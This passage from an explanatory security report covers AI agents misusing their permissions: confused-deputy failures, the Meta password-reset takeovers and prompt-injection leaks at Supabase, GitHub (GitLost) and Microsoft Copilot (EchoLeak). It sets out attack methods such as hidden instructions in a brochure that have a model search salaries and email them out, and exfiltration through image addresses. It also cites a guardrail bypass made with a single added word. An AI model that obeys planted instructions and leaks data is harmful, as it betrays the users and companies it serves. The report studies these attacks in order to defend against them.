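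Prompt injection is also a method, whereas escalation is an outcome. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by two conditions: the instruction comes from a source that has not signed in, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition excludes cases such as a recipe website telling a cooking agent to bake something at 350°F, because the user wants the agent to follow that instruction. Their example of direct prompt injection is a customer who tells a service agent to ignore its rules and explain a secret pricing algorithm. An internal auditor might be entitled to the same explanation, so direct prompt injection, unlike jailbreaking, depends on who is asking.

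*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy differently, as an agent that injected content manipulates into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. Ana's question about salaries contains no injected content, so it would not involve a confused deputy under that definition, although it is the standard case for Siu and colleagues. The same paper uses "prompt-injection privilege escalation" for content that makes an agent acquire or use permissions beyond those its task requires, which is close to Ji and colleagues' definition. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check which definitions each one uses.

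Oversharing is harder for the caller to distinguish from privilege escalation, because both look the same on the screen. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comic sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Microsoft says that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites shared with the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years.

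If the personnel department saved a list of planned redundancies in a folder open to all staff, the list would be one of Ana's 600 documents. The summarizer could show it to her without using any excess permissions. Limiting the service to her permissions would not prevent this, so somebody would have to correct the folder's settings.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells products for controlling agents, and Bargury gave no count. His description could fit either a shared service account or an overshared folder, so it doesn't show which is more common. Bargury said permission systems were lax partly because the effort of searching deterred curious employees, and an agent removes most of that effort.

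### Knowing what a task requires

Ji and colleagues concede that T_q, the set of actions a request requires, is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". An oracle here is an imagined source of correct answers. If only an oracle can identify the required actions, a real system cannot determine whether a given action is an escalation under their definition.

Even simple requests raise this difficulty. The summarizer could find the travel policy by searching for "travel policy" or "travel expenses". These are different actions, because an action includes its arguments, and neither is required, because either would be enough. Sometimes the right action also depends on what the model reads. If Ana asks it to email the policy to whoever runs the travel desk, nobody can specify the correct address until the summarizer has opened the policy, and by then a planted line may have supplied a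 false one.

Siu and colleagues admit a similar limitation in their own framework, which relies on five oracle functions. One identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action, and another traces each input to its sources. The other three extract the objective from the user's request, judge whether the run so far serves that objective, and judge whether a single action does. Siu and colleagues compare these functions to ideal functionalities in cryptography, which specify what a perfect protocol would achieve. They say finding which inputs acted as instructions is an open problem, and a language model used as a judge may be inconsistent, particularly under attack.

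Imperfect substitutes for judging each action can keep an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a set of tests that expose agents to prompt injection. A detector of injected text reduced the attack success rate, here the share of trials in which the agent completed the attacker's task, by 86%. But without attacks, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. Siu and colleagues treat the detector as an approximation of the function that judges single actions. The approximation seems loose because the detector does not directly compare an action with the user's objective, so a better judge might interfere less with ordinary tasks.

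A definition can be correct even if nobody can apply it to every case, so none of this shows that the definitions are wrong. Researchers who design a test can also decide which actions its tasks require. The objection matters more for defences, and there it affects the task definition more than Siu and colleagues' formula for a confused deputy, which doesn't use any of the five functions. Ordinary software can apply the formula if it knows who the user is, which resource the action would reach and what the permissions are. The document store already has the permissions and can apply the formula to each document that matches a search, so for Ana's salary request it lacks only her name.

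The oracle problem returns when the software must determine whose text caused a call, as with the planted line, or whether a model's answer reveals something that no single document contains. The formula also inherits any mistakes in the permissions it uses. It would allow Ana to read the redundancy list in the open folder because the store gives her access.

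## How a caller obtains data or actions by asking the model

The summarizer's application gets Ana's name from her sign-in, but the name is lost at one of four possible points between her question and the document store.

### Where Ana's identity drops out

Ana asks the summarizer what people in her department earn. The application keeps a session, a server record that links her browser to her account, so the software that runs the model's search could send her name with the query. Instead, it sends only the shared service account's login.

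Even if the builders correct this and send Ana's name with every search, the salary passages may still come back. An indexing program reads all 10,000 documents in advance, cuts them into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. If the program copied the text but not the access lists, the search can't check Ana's name against them. Copied lists also go out of date. If the program runs every Sunday and personnel removes Ana's access to a file on a Monday, she can get passages from it for six more days.

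Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of exposure. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems. Most of the protections proposed for stored documents remove or mask personal details, and far fewer deal with staff who are allowed to use a system but not to read everything in it. The review found no paper that discussed protecting the original passages stored alongside the vectors. On scales from 0 to 1, it rated access control for vector databases 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity. The literature search ended in July 2025, so later work may have filled some of the gap.

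An agent can also run on the credentials of the person who built it. Suppose Ben builds an agent, connects it to the document store by signing in once, and shares it with the whole company. When Ana asks the agent for the salary list, the store receives Ben's name instead of hers. It correctly applies Ben's permissions, returns the list, and logs that Ben opened it. If Ben is promoted, everyone who uses his agent gains his new permissions too. If he leaves and the company closes his account, the agent stops working for everyone, which is a good reason to move it to a shared service account.

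Finally, the service may reuse text that it produced for someone else. Running a model costs money, so the builders might cache each answer and return it when the same question is asked again. Suppose Ben, who is entitled to see the salary list, asks for a summary of it on Monday. When Ana asks the same question on Tuesday, the service sends her the answer it gave Ben. No permission check in the document store can prevent this, because the store receives no request on Tuesday. A shared memory, in which the model keeps notes for later conversations, can also expose a note from Ben's session to Ana. Bodea and colleagues list logs, conversation histories and cached outputs among the routes by which one person's prompts or answers can reach another.

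The builders could store each answer by caller as well as by question, but they would lose most of the saving from reusing answers. If 500 employees asked about the travel policy, the service would generate 500 summaries instead of one.

### The help-desk widget

When a visitor types a question into the help desk's web page, the request reaches the store without the visitor's identity or the widget's. The widget sends the question to the summarizer with an API key, a secret string that identifies the program making a request. The key identifies the widget but not the visitor, who could be an employee, a customer or someone who guessed the web address. The summarizer then calls the store under its own service account instead of the widget's identity, so the store doesn't apply its rule limiting the widget to 200 documents. A visitor who asks about salaries therefore triggers the same search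 of 10,000 documents as Ana does.

Passing on the widget's identity would restore the limit of 200 documents. Every visitor would have the same access, so those documents would have to be suitable for anyone who can open the page. To tell visitors apart, the company would have to make them sign in, which a help desk may not want because people often go there when they cannot sign in.

The missing identities also make it harder to investigate a leak. The store's log shows only that the service account opened the salary list. An investigator could compare the time of that entry with the application's record of Ana's session, but there may be no such record for an anonymous visitor.

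### How common shared and static credentials are

Studies of tool servers give some idea of how often the caller's identity is missing. Many models reach their tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools in a common format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined 87 MCP servers that connect models to existing web services. Of these, 42 (48.3%) used an API key, and 17.2% used a bearer token, a string that works for whoever presents it. Only nine (10.3%) used OAuth, a standard that lets a person grant a program limited access under their own account.

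If Ana runs a server on her own laptop with her own key, the web service applies her own permissions. But when several people share the server, the web service receives the same key for all of them, so a caller can get permissions beyond their own. The server could check each caller before using the key, but this seems to be rare. *From REST to MCP* found that 92.0% of the servers had only tools that passed calls to the web service, with no substantial logic of their own.

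*Exposed by Design* (2026) examined how callers log in to MCP servers on the public internet. Of the 414 running servers the researchers tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Most servers either required no login or accepted a static bearer token, which stays the same from one request to the next. In the cases the researchers reported to developers, these tokens were often predictable or empty. In a larger pool of 640 servers, 687 tools offered to run operating system commands for callers who presented no credential. A server that cannot identify its callers cannot apply their permissions.

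Servers open to the internet are probably less carefully secured than those inside a company's network, so 91.8% is likely too high for a setting like the summarizer's. But OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server uses the identity it receives. A server could sign Ana in through OAuth and then use one shared key for the service behind it, just as the summarizer signs her in with a password and then uses a shared key.

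### Why a summary escapes the controls on a file

If Ana obtained the salary file itself, some controls would still apply. The store checks the file's access list whenever someone opens it, and the mail system can block the file as an attachment if it has a label such as "confidential". Retrieval copies the file's text without the access list or label, and the new text that the model writes from it has neither. Ana can paste that new text into an email, and there is no label to make the mail system block it.

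Ben could cause the same leak by accident. He asks for a summary of the salary list, which he is allowed to have, and saves it in a project folder that forty people can open. The file inherits the folder's permissions. If personnel later restricts access to the salary list or deletes it, the summary stays in the folder.

Some companies scan outgoing text and block anything that closely matches a protected document. This works poorly on summaries, because a model can reword a passage completely and still include the sensitive figure. For example, the sentence "Ben earns 48,000" shares almost no text with the long table of names, grades and bank details it came from.

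It is also unclear who should be allowed to read a summary. A cautious rule would allow only people who can read every document it draws on. If four people can read the salary list and everyone can read the travel policy, only those four could read a summary of both. The same limit would apply even if all the summary took from the salary list was the date of the next pay review, which the whole company may already know.

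Most protections that researchers have proposed for this stage concern the model. Bodea and colleagues found that the vast majority consist of running the model on the organization's own computers or adding guardrails (filters on what a model receives or writes). They see a wide gap in protection against leaks from the retrieved documents.

### How much a persistent caller can extract

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a document collection a caller can copy just by sending questions and reading the answers. The attacker could guess the collection's general subject but did not know how the system worked, and had 200 queries. The study tested six published attacks on fourteen models and four collections, which ranged from 3,633 medical documents to 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker was not entitled to copy any of the documents, so every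 passage extracted counted as a leak.

Each attack combines a question, which makes the system retrieve passages, with an instruction intended to make the model repeat them. Zhang and colleagues measured the two parts separately. Let N be the number of queries and k the number of passages retrieved for each, so that an ideal attack would extract k × N different passages. Coverage is the number of different passages retrieved, divided by k × N. The trigger rate is the share of queries for which the answer reproduced at least one retrieved passage. Leakage is the number of different passages reproduced, again divided by k × N, and it turned out to be close to the product of the other two:

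leakage ≈ coverage × trigger rate

For one attack on the Enron emails, with GPT-5.1 writing the answers, coverage was 85.7% and the trigger rate was 99.0%. Their product is 84.8%, close to the measured leakage of 83.2%. With DeepSeek-V3, coverage was 75.4% but the trigger rate was only 12.0%, so the product was 9.0%, and measured leakage was 6.8%. Retrieval therefore supplied the protected text to both models at similar rates, and most of the difference in leakage came from how often each model repeated it.

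The highest leakage was 88.3%, when the same attack ran against Gemini 3 Flash on the Enron emails. A low figure for one attack is little reassurance, since DeepSeek-V3 leaked 6.8% under this attack but 64.4% under another. Models that scored higher on a test of following instructions also tended to leak more (correlation 0.58, p = 0.039). The sample of models is small, but the result makes sense because the attack is itself an instruction.

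The limit of 200 queries also affects how much of a collection an attack can cover. In a longer test, one attack covered 30.4% of a collection after 500 queries and 83.7% after 6,000.

Zhang and colleagues then compared systems with and without a summarizer, using six models and three of the collections. Unlike the one Ana uses, their summarizer is a separate model that picks out the relevant parts of the retrieved passages before another model writes the answer. The table gives averages over the six models. Faithfulness, scored out of 100, measures how well the answer keeps to the retrieved text.

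| Collection | Leakage without summarizer | Leakage with summarizer | Faithfulness without | Faithfulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 6.4% | 0.6% | 64 | 35 |
| Medical | 11.4% | 7.7% | 56 | 52 |
| Financial | 17.6% | 6.8% | 71 | 61 |

Leakage and answer quality both fell on average for every collection. On the medical documents, however, leakage rose from 4.0% to 7.0% for Kimi K2 and from 6.8% to 8.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

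These figures probably make a summarizer look safer than it would be for the salary list. A passage counted as leaked only if more than half of its words appeared in the answer in the same order. Shortening the passages makes such a match less likely, even if the sensitive details remain. The summarizer was also instructed to keep all numbers and dates unchanged, so a salary could pass through it and still not count as a leak. A summarizer can therefore help protect an expensive collection from wholesale copying while doing little for a company that wants to protect a single figure.

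Filters had a similar weakness. For one attack on the financial documents, a model that screened incoming questions for bad intent cut leakage from 57.5% to 0.2%. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the instruction as a harmless-looking task, leakage rose to 59.6% with the screening still on. A second filter, which blocked answers that closely matched the retrieved text, cut that to 26.5%.

### A medical assistant that returned another patient's record

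A simple request may be enough for a caller to obtain a particular record. In January 2026, Lucas Laise of the security company Quarkslab published a demonstration with a deliberately flawed medical assistant. A patient signs in and asks about their own records. The model answers by calling a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's medical history without checking who is signed in.

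Laise signed in as patient 1 and asked for another patient's history, and the assistant supplied it. Laise then added a line to the model's standing instructions restricting it to the signed-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when Laise asked the assistant to analyze a web page containing a hidden instruction, it disclosed the other patient's record again.

The fix that worked was to make the tool compare the requested patient number with the user's number in the session and return an error if they differed. With this check in place, the hidden instruction failed even after Laise restored the model's original, weaker instructions. A shorter version removes the patient number from the tool's arguments, so that the tool always fetches the signed-in user's record and the model cannot choose a different one.

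The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and Quarkslab gives no number of trials, so it is weak evidence about how often a current model would hand over the record. The result for the repaired tool is stronger, because the comparison gives the same result whichever model supplies the patient number. But it covers an easy case, in which each patient may see exactly one record. A doctor may see many, so the version without a patient number would be useless to her, and the tool would need a list of her patients. The summarizer would likewise need a list of Ana's 600 documents.

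### The Instagram account takeovers

A caller can also obtain actions by asking the model. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced in March 2026 that an AI support assistant would be available to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and could reset passwords. People locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask it to email them a reset link.

Attackers soon used the assistant to get into other people's accounts. They asked it to use an email address they controlled for the target account, and the system sent the recovery message to that address. They could then set a new password and sign in. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video of the method showed the attacker first connecting through a server near the account holder's home town. The attackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires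 proof of identity beyond a password.

*Data Breach Notices* (Office of the Maine Attorney General, 2026) lists 17 April as the start of the breach and 31 May as the date of its discovery. Instructions were spreading on Telegram on 31 May. Attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and took over short usernames that they hoped to sell. Meta told state officials that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, but *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) mentions reports of takeovers continuing into early June.

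Meta notified 20,225 people. It described its count for Nebraska as an upper bound because some people who signed in after a reset may have been the rightful owners. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) describes internal documents that list about 34,000 affected accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The other 14,000 or so affected accounts may be ones for which someone requested a reset but could not sign in, for example because of multi-factor authentication. Attackers who got in could read private messages and see the owner's phone number and date of birth, but Meta could not tell what they had viewed.

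#### Two explanations and what they imply

Stack Overflow describes the assistant as a confused deputy because it could start a password reset for any account, not just those belonging to the person in the chat. The article adds that companies have often left checks on such requests to human judgment. A support worker might have become suspicious when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. Replacing the worker with the assistant removed that check, but the rest of the system still relied on it.

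Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributes the failure to a bug in a separate code path. Because of the bug, the system did not check that the address supplied in the chat matched the one on the account. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, also told reporters that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

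The two explanations are compatible. Hardy's compiler also did what its programmers had written it to do. If the deputy is the whole service rather than the model alone, Meta's bug is the missing check in premise 3. The service had permission to send reset links, the caller's text supplied the address, and no working check outside the model confirmed that the caller was allowed to receive a link for that account.

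The two explanations call for repairs of different sizes. If the cause was one bug, Meta needs to fix one check, and the assistant can return unchanged. Meta's plan is close to this. Meta says it will make the recovery system verify the address before relaunching the tool, and will review similar account recovery systems on its other platforms. Internal documents described by Isaac and Tan show that Meta paused one experiment and left its other AI products running. If the cause was a confused deputy, any action the assistant can take could lack the same check, so Meta would need to check who is asking before each one. A review limited to account recovery would not cover, for instance, a tool that issues refunds.

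Under either explanation, a better model is not the main fix. Even a more cautious model would need to be given the account's address, and ordinary code can compare two addresses.

Stack Overflow proposes that the code refuse to change a recovery address unless the session belongs to the account's owner. That would have stopped the attacks, but it would also have shut out the people the tool was built for, who cannot sign in and so have no session. To the system, a locked-out owner has no more rights over the account than a stranger. The check has to rely on something the owner set up earlier, such as the address on file, as Meta's repair does. That still leaves out owners who have lost access to that mailbox too. Turning away every locked-out owner would mean fewer recovered accounts, since Meta says its automated support increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who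 recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year.

It is hard to say how much the language model contributed, because an ordinary web form with the same bug would also have sent reset links to strangers. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that attackers also talk human support staff into giving away access to accounts.

The scale of the attack offered another chance to catch it. The 20,225 accounts over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May average about 460 a day, though the pace was probably uneven. Stack Overflow suggests watching for a single privileged action that repeats across unrelated accounts. Counting reset links sent to addresses not already on the account would have done this without anyone reading the conversations. That count should have been zero while the check was working.

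## Instructions that arrive in a document or from another agent

The attackers who took over Instagram accounts typed their requests to the assistant themselves. In indirect prompt injection, the caller can be honest, and the attacker gains by planting instructions in text that the model reads while working on the caller's request. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that source and does not have to be in contact with the agent when it acts.

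### A brochure with an extra line

Suppose a recruiter wants to know what the company's staff earn so that he can offer some of them more, but he has no account there. He emails the training department a brochure of courses that contains a line of white text on a white background. Somebody saves the brochure in a folder that Ana can read, and the indexing program adds it to the store's index.

Some weeks later, Ana asks the summarizer which courses run in spring.

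1. The software searches for spring courses, and retrieval copies passages from the brochure into the model's input, including the white line. The model receives only the characters, so their colour makes no difference.
2. The line directs the model to look up salaries as well and to email the result to an address that resembles a training company's. The model writes a second tool call, `search_documents(query: "salaries")`.
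3. The document store checks the service account, which may read the salary list, and returns the passages.
4. The model writes a third tool call, which emails the passages to the recruiter. The mail system checks only that the service may send mail.
5. The model answers Ana's question about courses.

The recruiter has used the service account's permissions without calling the service. Ana gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything. If an investigator later traces the salary search to her session, the investigator will probably suspect her.

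Planted text can do harm even when a model has no tools. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the application. The applicant gets a favourable verdict but no access to anything. The recruiter gains more because the summarizer can search and send.

### What the excess permissions add

Because the service account can read all 10,000 documents, the white line can expose any of them. If the service acted with Ana's permissions, the store would leave out the salary list in step 3, and the line could expose only the 600 documents she can read. The recruiter has no right to read those either, so the limit would reduce the leak but not prevent it.

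The figure of 600 applies only when Ana is the caller. The brochure stays in the index, and the line can take effect whenever anyone asks about courses. If Ben asks, the service would act with his permissions, which include the salary list. Suppose Ben may read 900 documents, of which Ana may read 500. Over the two requests, the line could reach 600 + 900 − 500 = 1,000 documents. As more people ask, it could reach everything any of them may read.

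Even so, the limit makes it much harder for the recruiter to succeed. The recruiter has to wait until someone entitled to see salaries asks a question that retrieves the brochure. With the shared service account, that question could come from anyone, including an anonymous visitor to the help desk's web page.

The line also needs a way to get the data out, which the email tool provides. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The summarizer has all three. Excess permissions are not on the list because an agent with exactly its caller's permissions can usually still reach private data, but they increase how much it can reach.

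### How often a model obeys planted text

This matters only if the model follows the line. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one model did so in an assistant built to preview web addresses, as many chat applications do. When a user's message contains an address, the software fetches the page and copies its title, description and text into the model's input. The user doesn't have to look at the page.

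In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine technical requirement, to make a web request to a server that the researchers controlled and to include a secret in it. The secret was already in the model's input. Lan and colleagues varied three things:

- where on the page the instruction was: the title, the description, the body or the text of a link
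- whether the address led straight to the page or through a series of redirects
- whether the model had to send the secret whole or in four pieces

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The researchers ran each one 30 times, for a total of 480 runs, all on their own hardware with qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model.

The researchers' server received at least one request from the model in 423 of 480 runs, an attack success rate of 88.1%. It received none in 120 control runs with harmless pages. When the model had to send the secret whole, the instruction worked almost equally well in all four places (238 of 240 runs). It worked less often when the model had to send the secret in pieces (185 of 240 runs).

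In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw gave no sign that anything else had happened. A filter that inspects only answers would therefore miss nearly all of these attacks, and so would Ana if she relied on reading her answers.

Splitting the secret is meant to defeat filters that inspect each outgoing request. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. But Lan and colleagues report 15.8% for the first three requests together, which by their own definition should be at least as high as the figure for the first alone. The results for split secrets therefore deserve less weight than the simple count of requests that arrived.

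The experiment tests premise 2, that text can determine the service's actions, but it does not test excess permissions. The secret was in the input from the start, so no account had to read anything for the attacker, and a service with no excess permissions would have leaked it just as often.

The set-up also favoured the attacker, because the builders' instructions covered little except the format for tool calls and contained no warning about web pages. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that larger models might do worse because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions better.

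Results from larger models give that argument little support. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to get 13 models, most of them leading ones at the time, to follow planted instructions. The 41 scenarios included agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attempt usually succeeded only if the model took a specified harmful action and kept any sign of it out of its final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance.

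The gap between 88.1% and 3.2% overstates the difference between the models, because Lan and colleagues repeated instructions that worked, whereas the competitors' attempts include all their failed drafts. Unlike the recruiter, the competitors could also see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

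A low success rate per attempt is still a risk if an attacker can easily make many attempts. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A brochure that 200 employees ask about would give the recruiter 200 attempts from one email, though they would not be independent, since a model that ignores a line once will probably ignore it again. The recruiter might also be able to copy someone else's wording, since Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

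Lan and colleagues also tested some defences, with 30 runs each, against a version of the attack that always succeeded without defences. Instructing the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the leak rate to 66.7%. Tagging the page's text as untrusted made no difference, and the two measures together reduced the rate to 56.7%. Blocking requests to any server outside a short approved list reduced it to zero, although the model still tried to leak data every time.

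It is puzzling that the model made no attempts at all when a filter blocked random-looking strings in web addresses. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings while the filter was active, but the filter, as they describe it, gave the model no sign that it was there. The result for the approved list is easier to interpret because the list acts on a request the model has already made. But its perfect score depends on the attacker's server being clearly off the list, and an attacker may find a way through a server that is on it.

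Tests like these measure whether text can steer a model. Mellafe Zuvic separates this from whether the surrounding software checks the resulting call. In products, the outcome also depends on which account carries out the call.

### Supabase and the support ticket

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes an attack that a team at General Analysis devised against a typical set-up of Supabase, a database service for software developers. A developer connects Cursor, a coding assistant, to a Supabase database through an MCP server and asks it to list the latest support tickets. One customer has written a ticket that tells the assistant to read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services, and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The assistant does this, and the customer reloads the ticket and reads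 the tokens.

The database had row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read. These rules did not protect the tokens because the assistant connected through an account called `service_role`, which is exempt from them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) rejects the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying that the rules remain fully enforced, but concedes that the server ran at a higher privilege in this case. These statements are compatible because, as Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains, the agent never used an account that the rules covered.

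The account had far more permissions than the customer who wrote the ticket. It may not have had more than the caller, a developer who could presumably open the whole database anyway. If a support worker with access only to tickets had used the same assistant, the account would have had more permissions than both the support worker and the customer.

Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have prevented the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, because the model can read sensitive data and include it in its output. If the developer is allowed to see that data, this is harmful mainly when the output goes somewhere else, such as to another tool that can send messages.

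Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a working application. Its documentation describes the server as designed only for development and testing. A developer can follow this advice by working on a copy with invented customers, but the summarizer's builders cannot, because employees want summaries of the company's real documents.

Supabase says no customer has reported a leak through its MCP server. But it admits in its post that many people who build applications with AI assistants work directly on production databases, with no security team to stop them.

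### GitLost and the public issue

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On many public repositories, anyone can open an issue, a post that reports a fault or makes a request. In February 2026, GitHub released Agentic Workflows, which let an AI agent read and respond to issues without human involvement. The security company Noma found a way to make such an agent publish private files, and named the flaw GitLost.

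The workflow that Noma tested started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and text, and posted a comment in reply, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports that Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. When GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the introductory files of a public and a private repository and posted them in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails had blocked other versions of the text, but the researchers got past them by adding one connecting word.

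The agent used the workflow's permissions. These are hard to compare with the caller's, because automation started the task, not a person like Ana. The only person whose wishes the agent carried out was the person who wrote the issue, who could read public repositories but not private ones. The leak depended on the agent having more access than that person. If the workflow could have read only the repository that contained the issue, the agent could have published only what was already public.

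Opinions differ on whose fault this was. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that restricts an agent to named repositories. Noma considers the problem a design flaw that no code change can fix, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. GitHub later updated its documentation, but Noma believes the flaw remains, according to kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*.

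Both views seem partly right. An organization whose agent needs only one repository can use the setting to remove the excess permissions. But some agents need several repositories to give useful replies. If such an agent also reads issues from strangers and posts public comments, the setting cannot keep private files out of those comments.

In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had already described a similar attack, in which a prompt-injected agent with command-line access could collect credentials from files and logs and hide them in public issues or comments. GitHub's first measure was to run the agent in an isolated container with firewalled internet access. That makes it harder to send data to an attacker's server, but the GitLost agent posted its data on GitHub itself, through the comment tool it was supposed to use.

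The combination is common among agents that help maintain software. *GitInject* (2026) describes agents that read descriptions, issues and comments from outside contributors while holding permissions inherited from the workflow. Those permissions typically include access to the repository and the ability to run commands, and in some set-ups the agent can start further workflows.

### EchoLeak and the outsider's email

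An outsider could also get data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing a user. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs did it. The recipient did not have to click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it would retrieve the attacker's email along with the recipient's own messages and files.

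The researchers had to get past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. They worded the email as though they were addressing its human reader and never mentioned an AI. They also needed Copilot to retrieve the email without knowing what the recipient would ask, so they wrote a long email with many sections, each introduced as a guide to a topic employees often ask about, such as leave or joining the company. If the index split the email into passages, each could match a different question. The recruiter could do the same with his brochure.

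The instructions got the data out by telling the model to put the most sensitive information from its input in the web address of an image. A browser requests that address when it displays the image, which sends the data without a click. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it didn't recognize an alternative way of writing them. The page also allowed images only from approved sites. These included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch another address on request, so the researchers sent the data through Teams to their own server.

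As this last step shows, the approved list in *Silent Egress* protects data only if none of the sites on it will forward a request elsewhere. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that attackers can route data through trusted sites.

Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, files and chats using the employee's own permissions, and the employee was entitled to read what it found. The attack did not require any check on the employee's access to fail, although TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* says that EchoLeak circumvented Copilot's permission model. Microsoft could have applied the employee's permissions perfectly and still lost the data, because it went to the sender of the email. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses a more privileged one to reach protected resources, which is close to Hardy's description of the compiler.

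Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Analyses in June confirmed that no real attacker had used it, according to a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025).

Security researchers reported the cases at Supabase, GitHub and Microsoft, and none is a known theft. The cases show that the route existed in real products, but not how often criminals use it. There is some evidence that people are trying to use it. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten sets of planted instructions on the open web in April 2026. This does not show how many agents followed them.

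### Whose permissions the text borrows

| Case | Permissions used | More than the caller's? | More than the text's author's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's brochure | The service account's | Yes, by 9,400 documents | Yes |
| Supabase | The `service_role` account's | Probably not, if the developer controlled the database | Yes |
| GitLost | The workflow's | No person was the caller | Yes |
| EchoLeak | The employee's | No | Yes |

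Limiting the service to its caller's permissions would help most in the brochure case. It would not help with EchoLeak, where Microsoft already had such a limit, and probably would not help with Supabase. How to apply it to GitLost is unclear. In every case, the model used permissions that whoever wrote the text did not have.

David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once the summarizer had read the recruiter's brochure, it could open only what the recruiter could open, so the search for salaries would fail. The rule would also have prevented the other leaks.

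The rule would also prevent a lot of useful work. Ana might want to compare the prices in the brochure with her department's training budget. The summarizer could not open the budget after reading the brochure. It might be allowed to read the budget first, but only if it then lost the ability to send anything to outsiders. Her request is safe as long as the brochure supplies only prices and doesn't affect which documents the model opens or where it sends them. The rule depends only on what the model has read, so it cannot separate safe uses of the brochure from unsafe ones.

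### The search agent and the front door

Some builders divide a job among several models, each with its own tools. Suppose the summarizer's builders move its email tool to a separate mail agent. The white line in the brochure can no longer make the summarizer send an email, but it might make the summarizer ask the mail agent to send one. The mail agent then receives a request from another part of the company's system, with no sign that a recruiter wrote it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) identifies the general risk that agents may accept instructions or summaries from one another without verifying the authority behind them.

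Ji and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulated home whose system includes an agent that controls the smart locks. The resident installs a third-party web browser that comes with a search agent. This agent can search the web but has no tool for opening doors.

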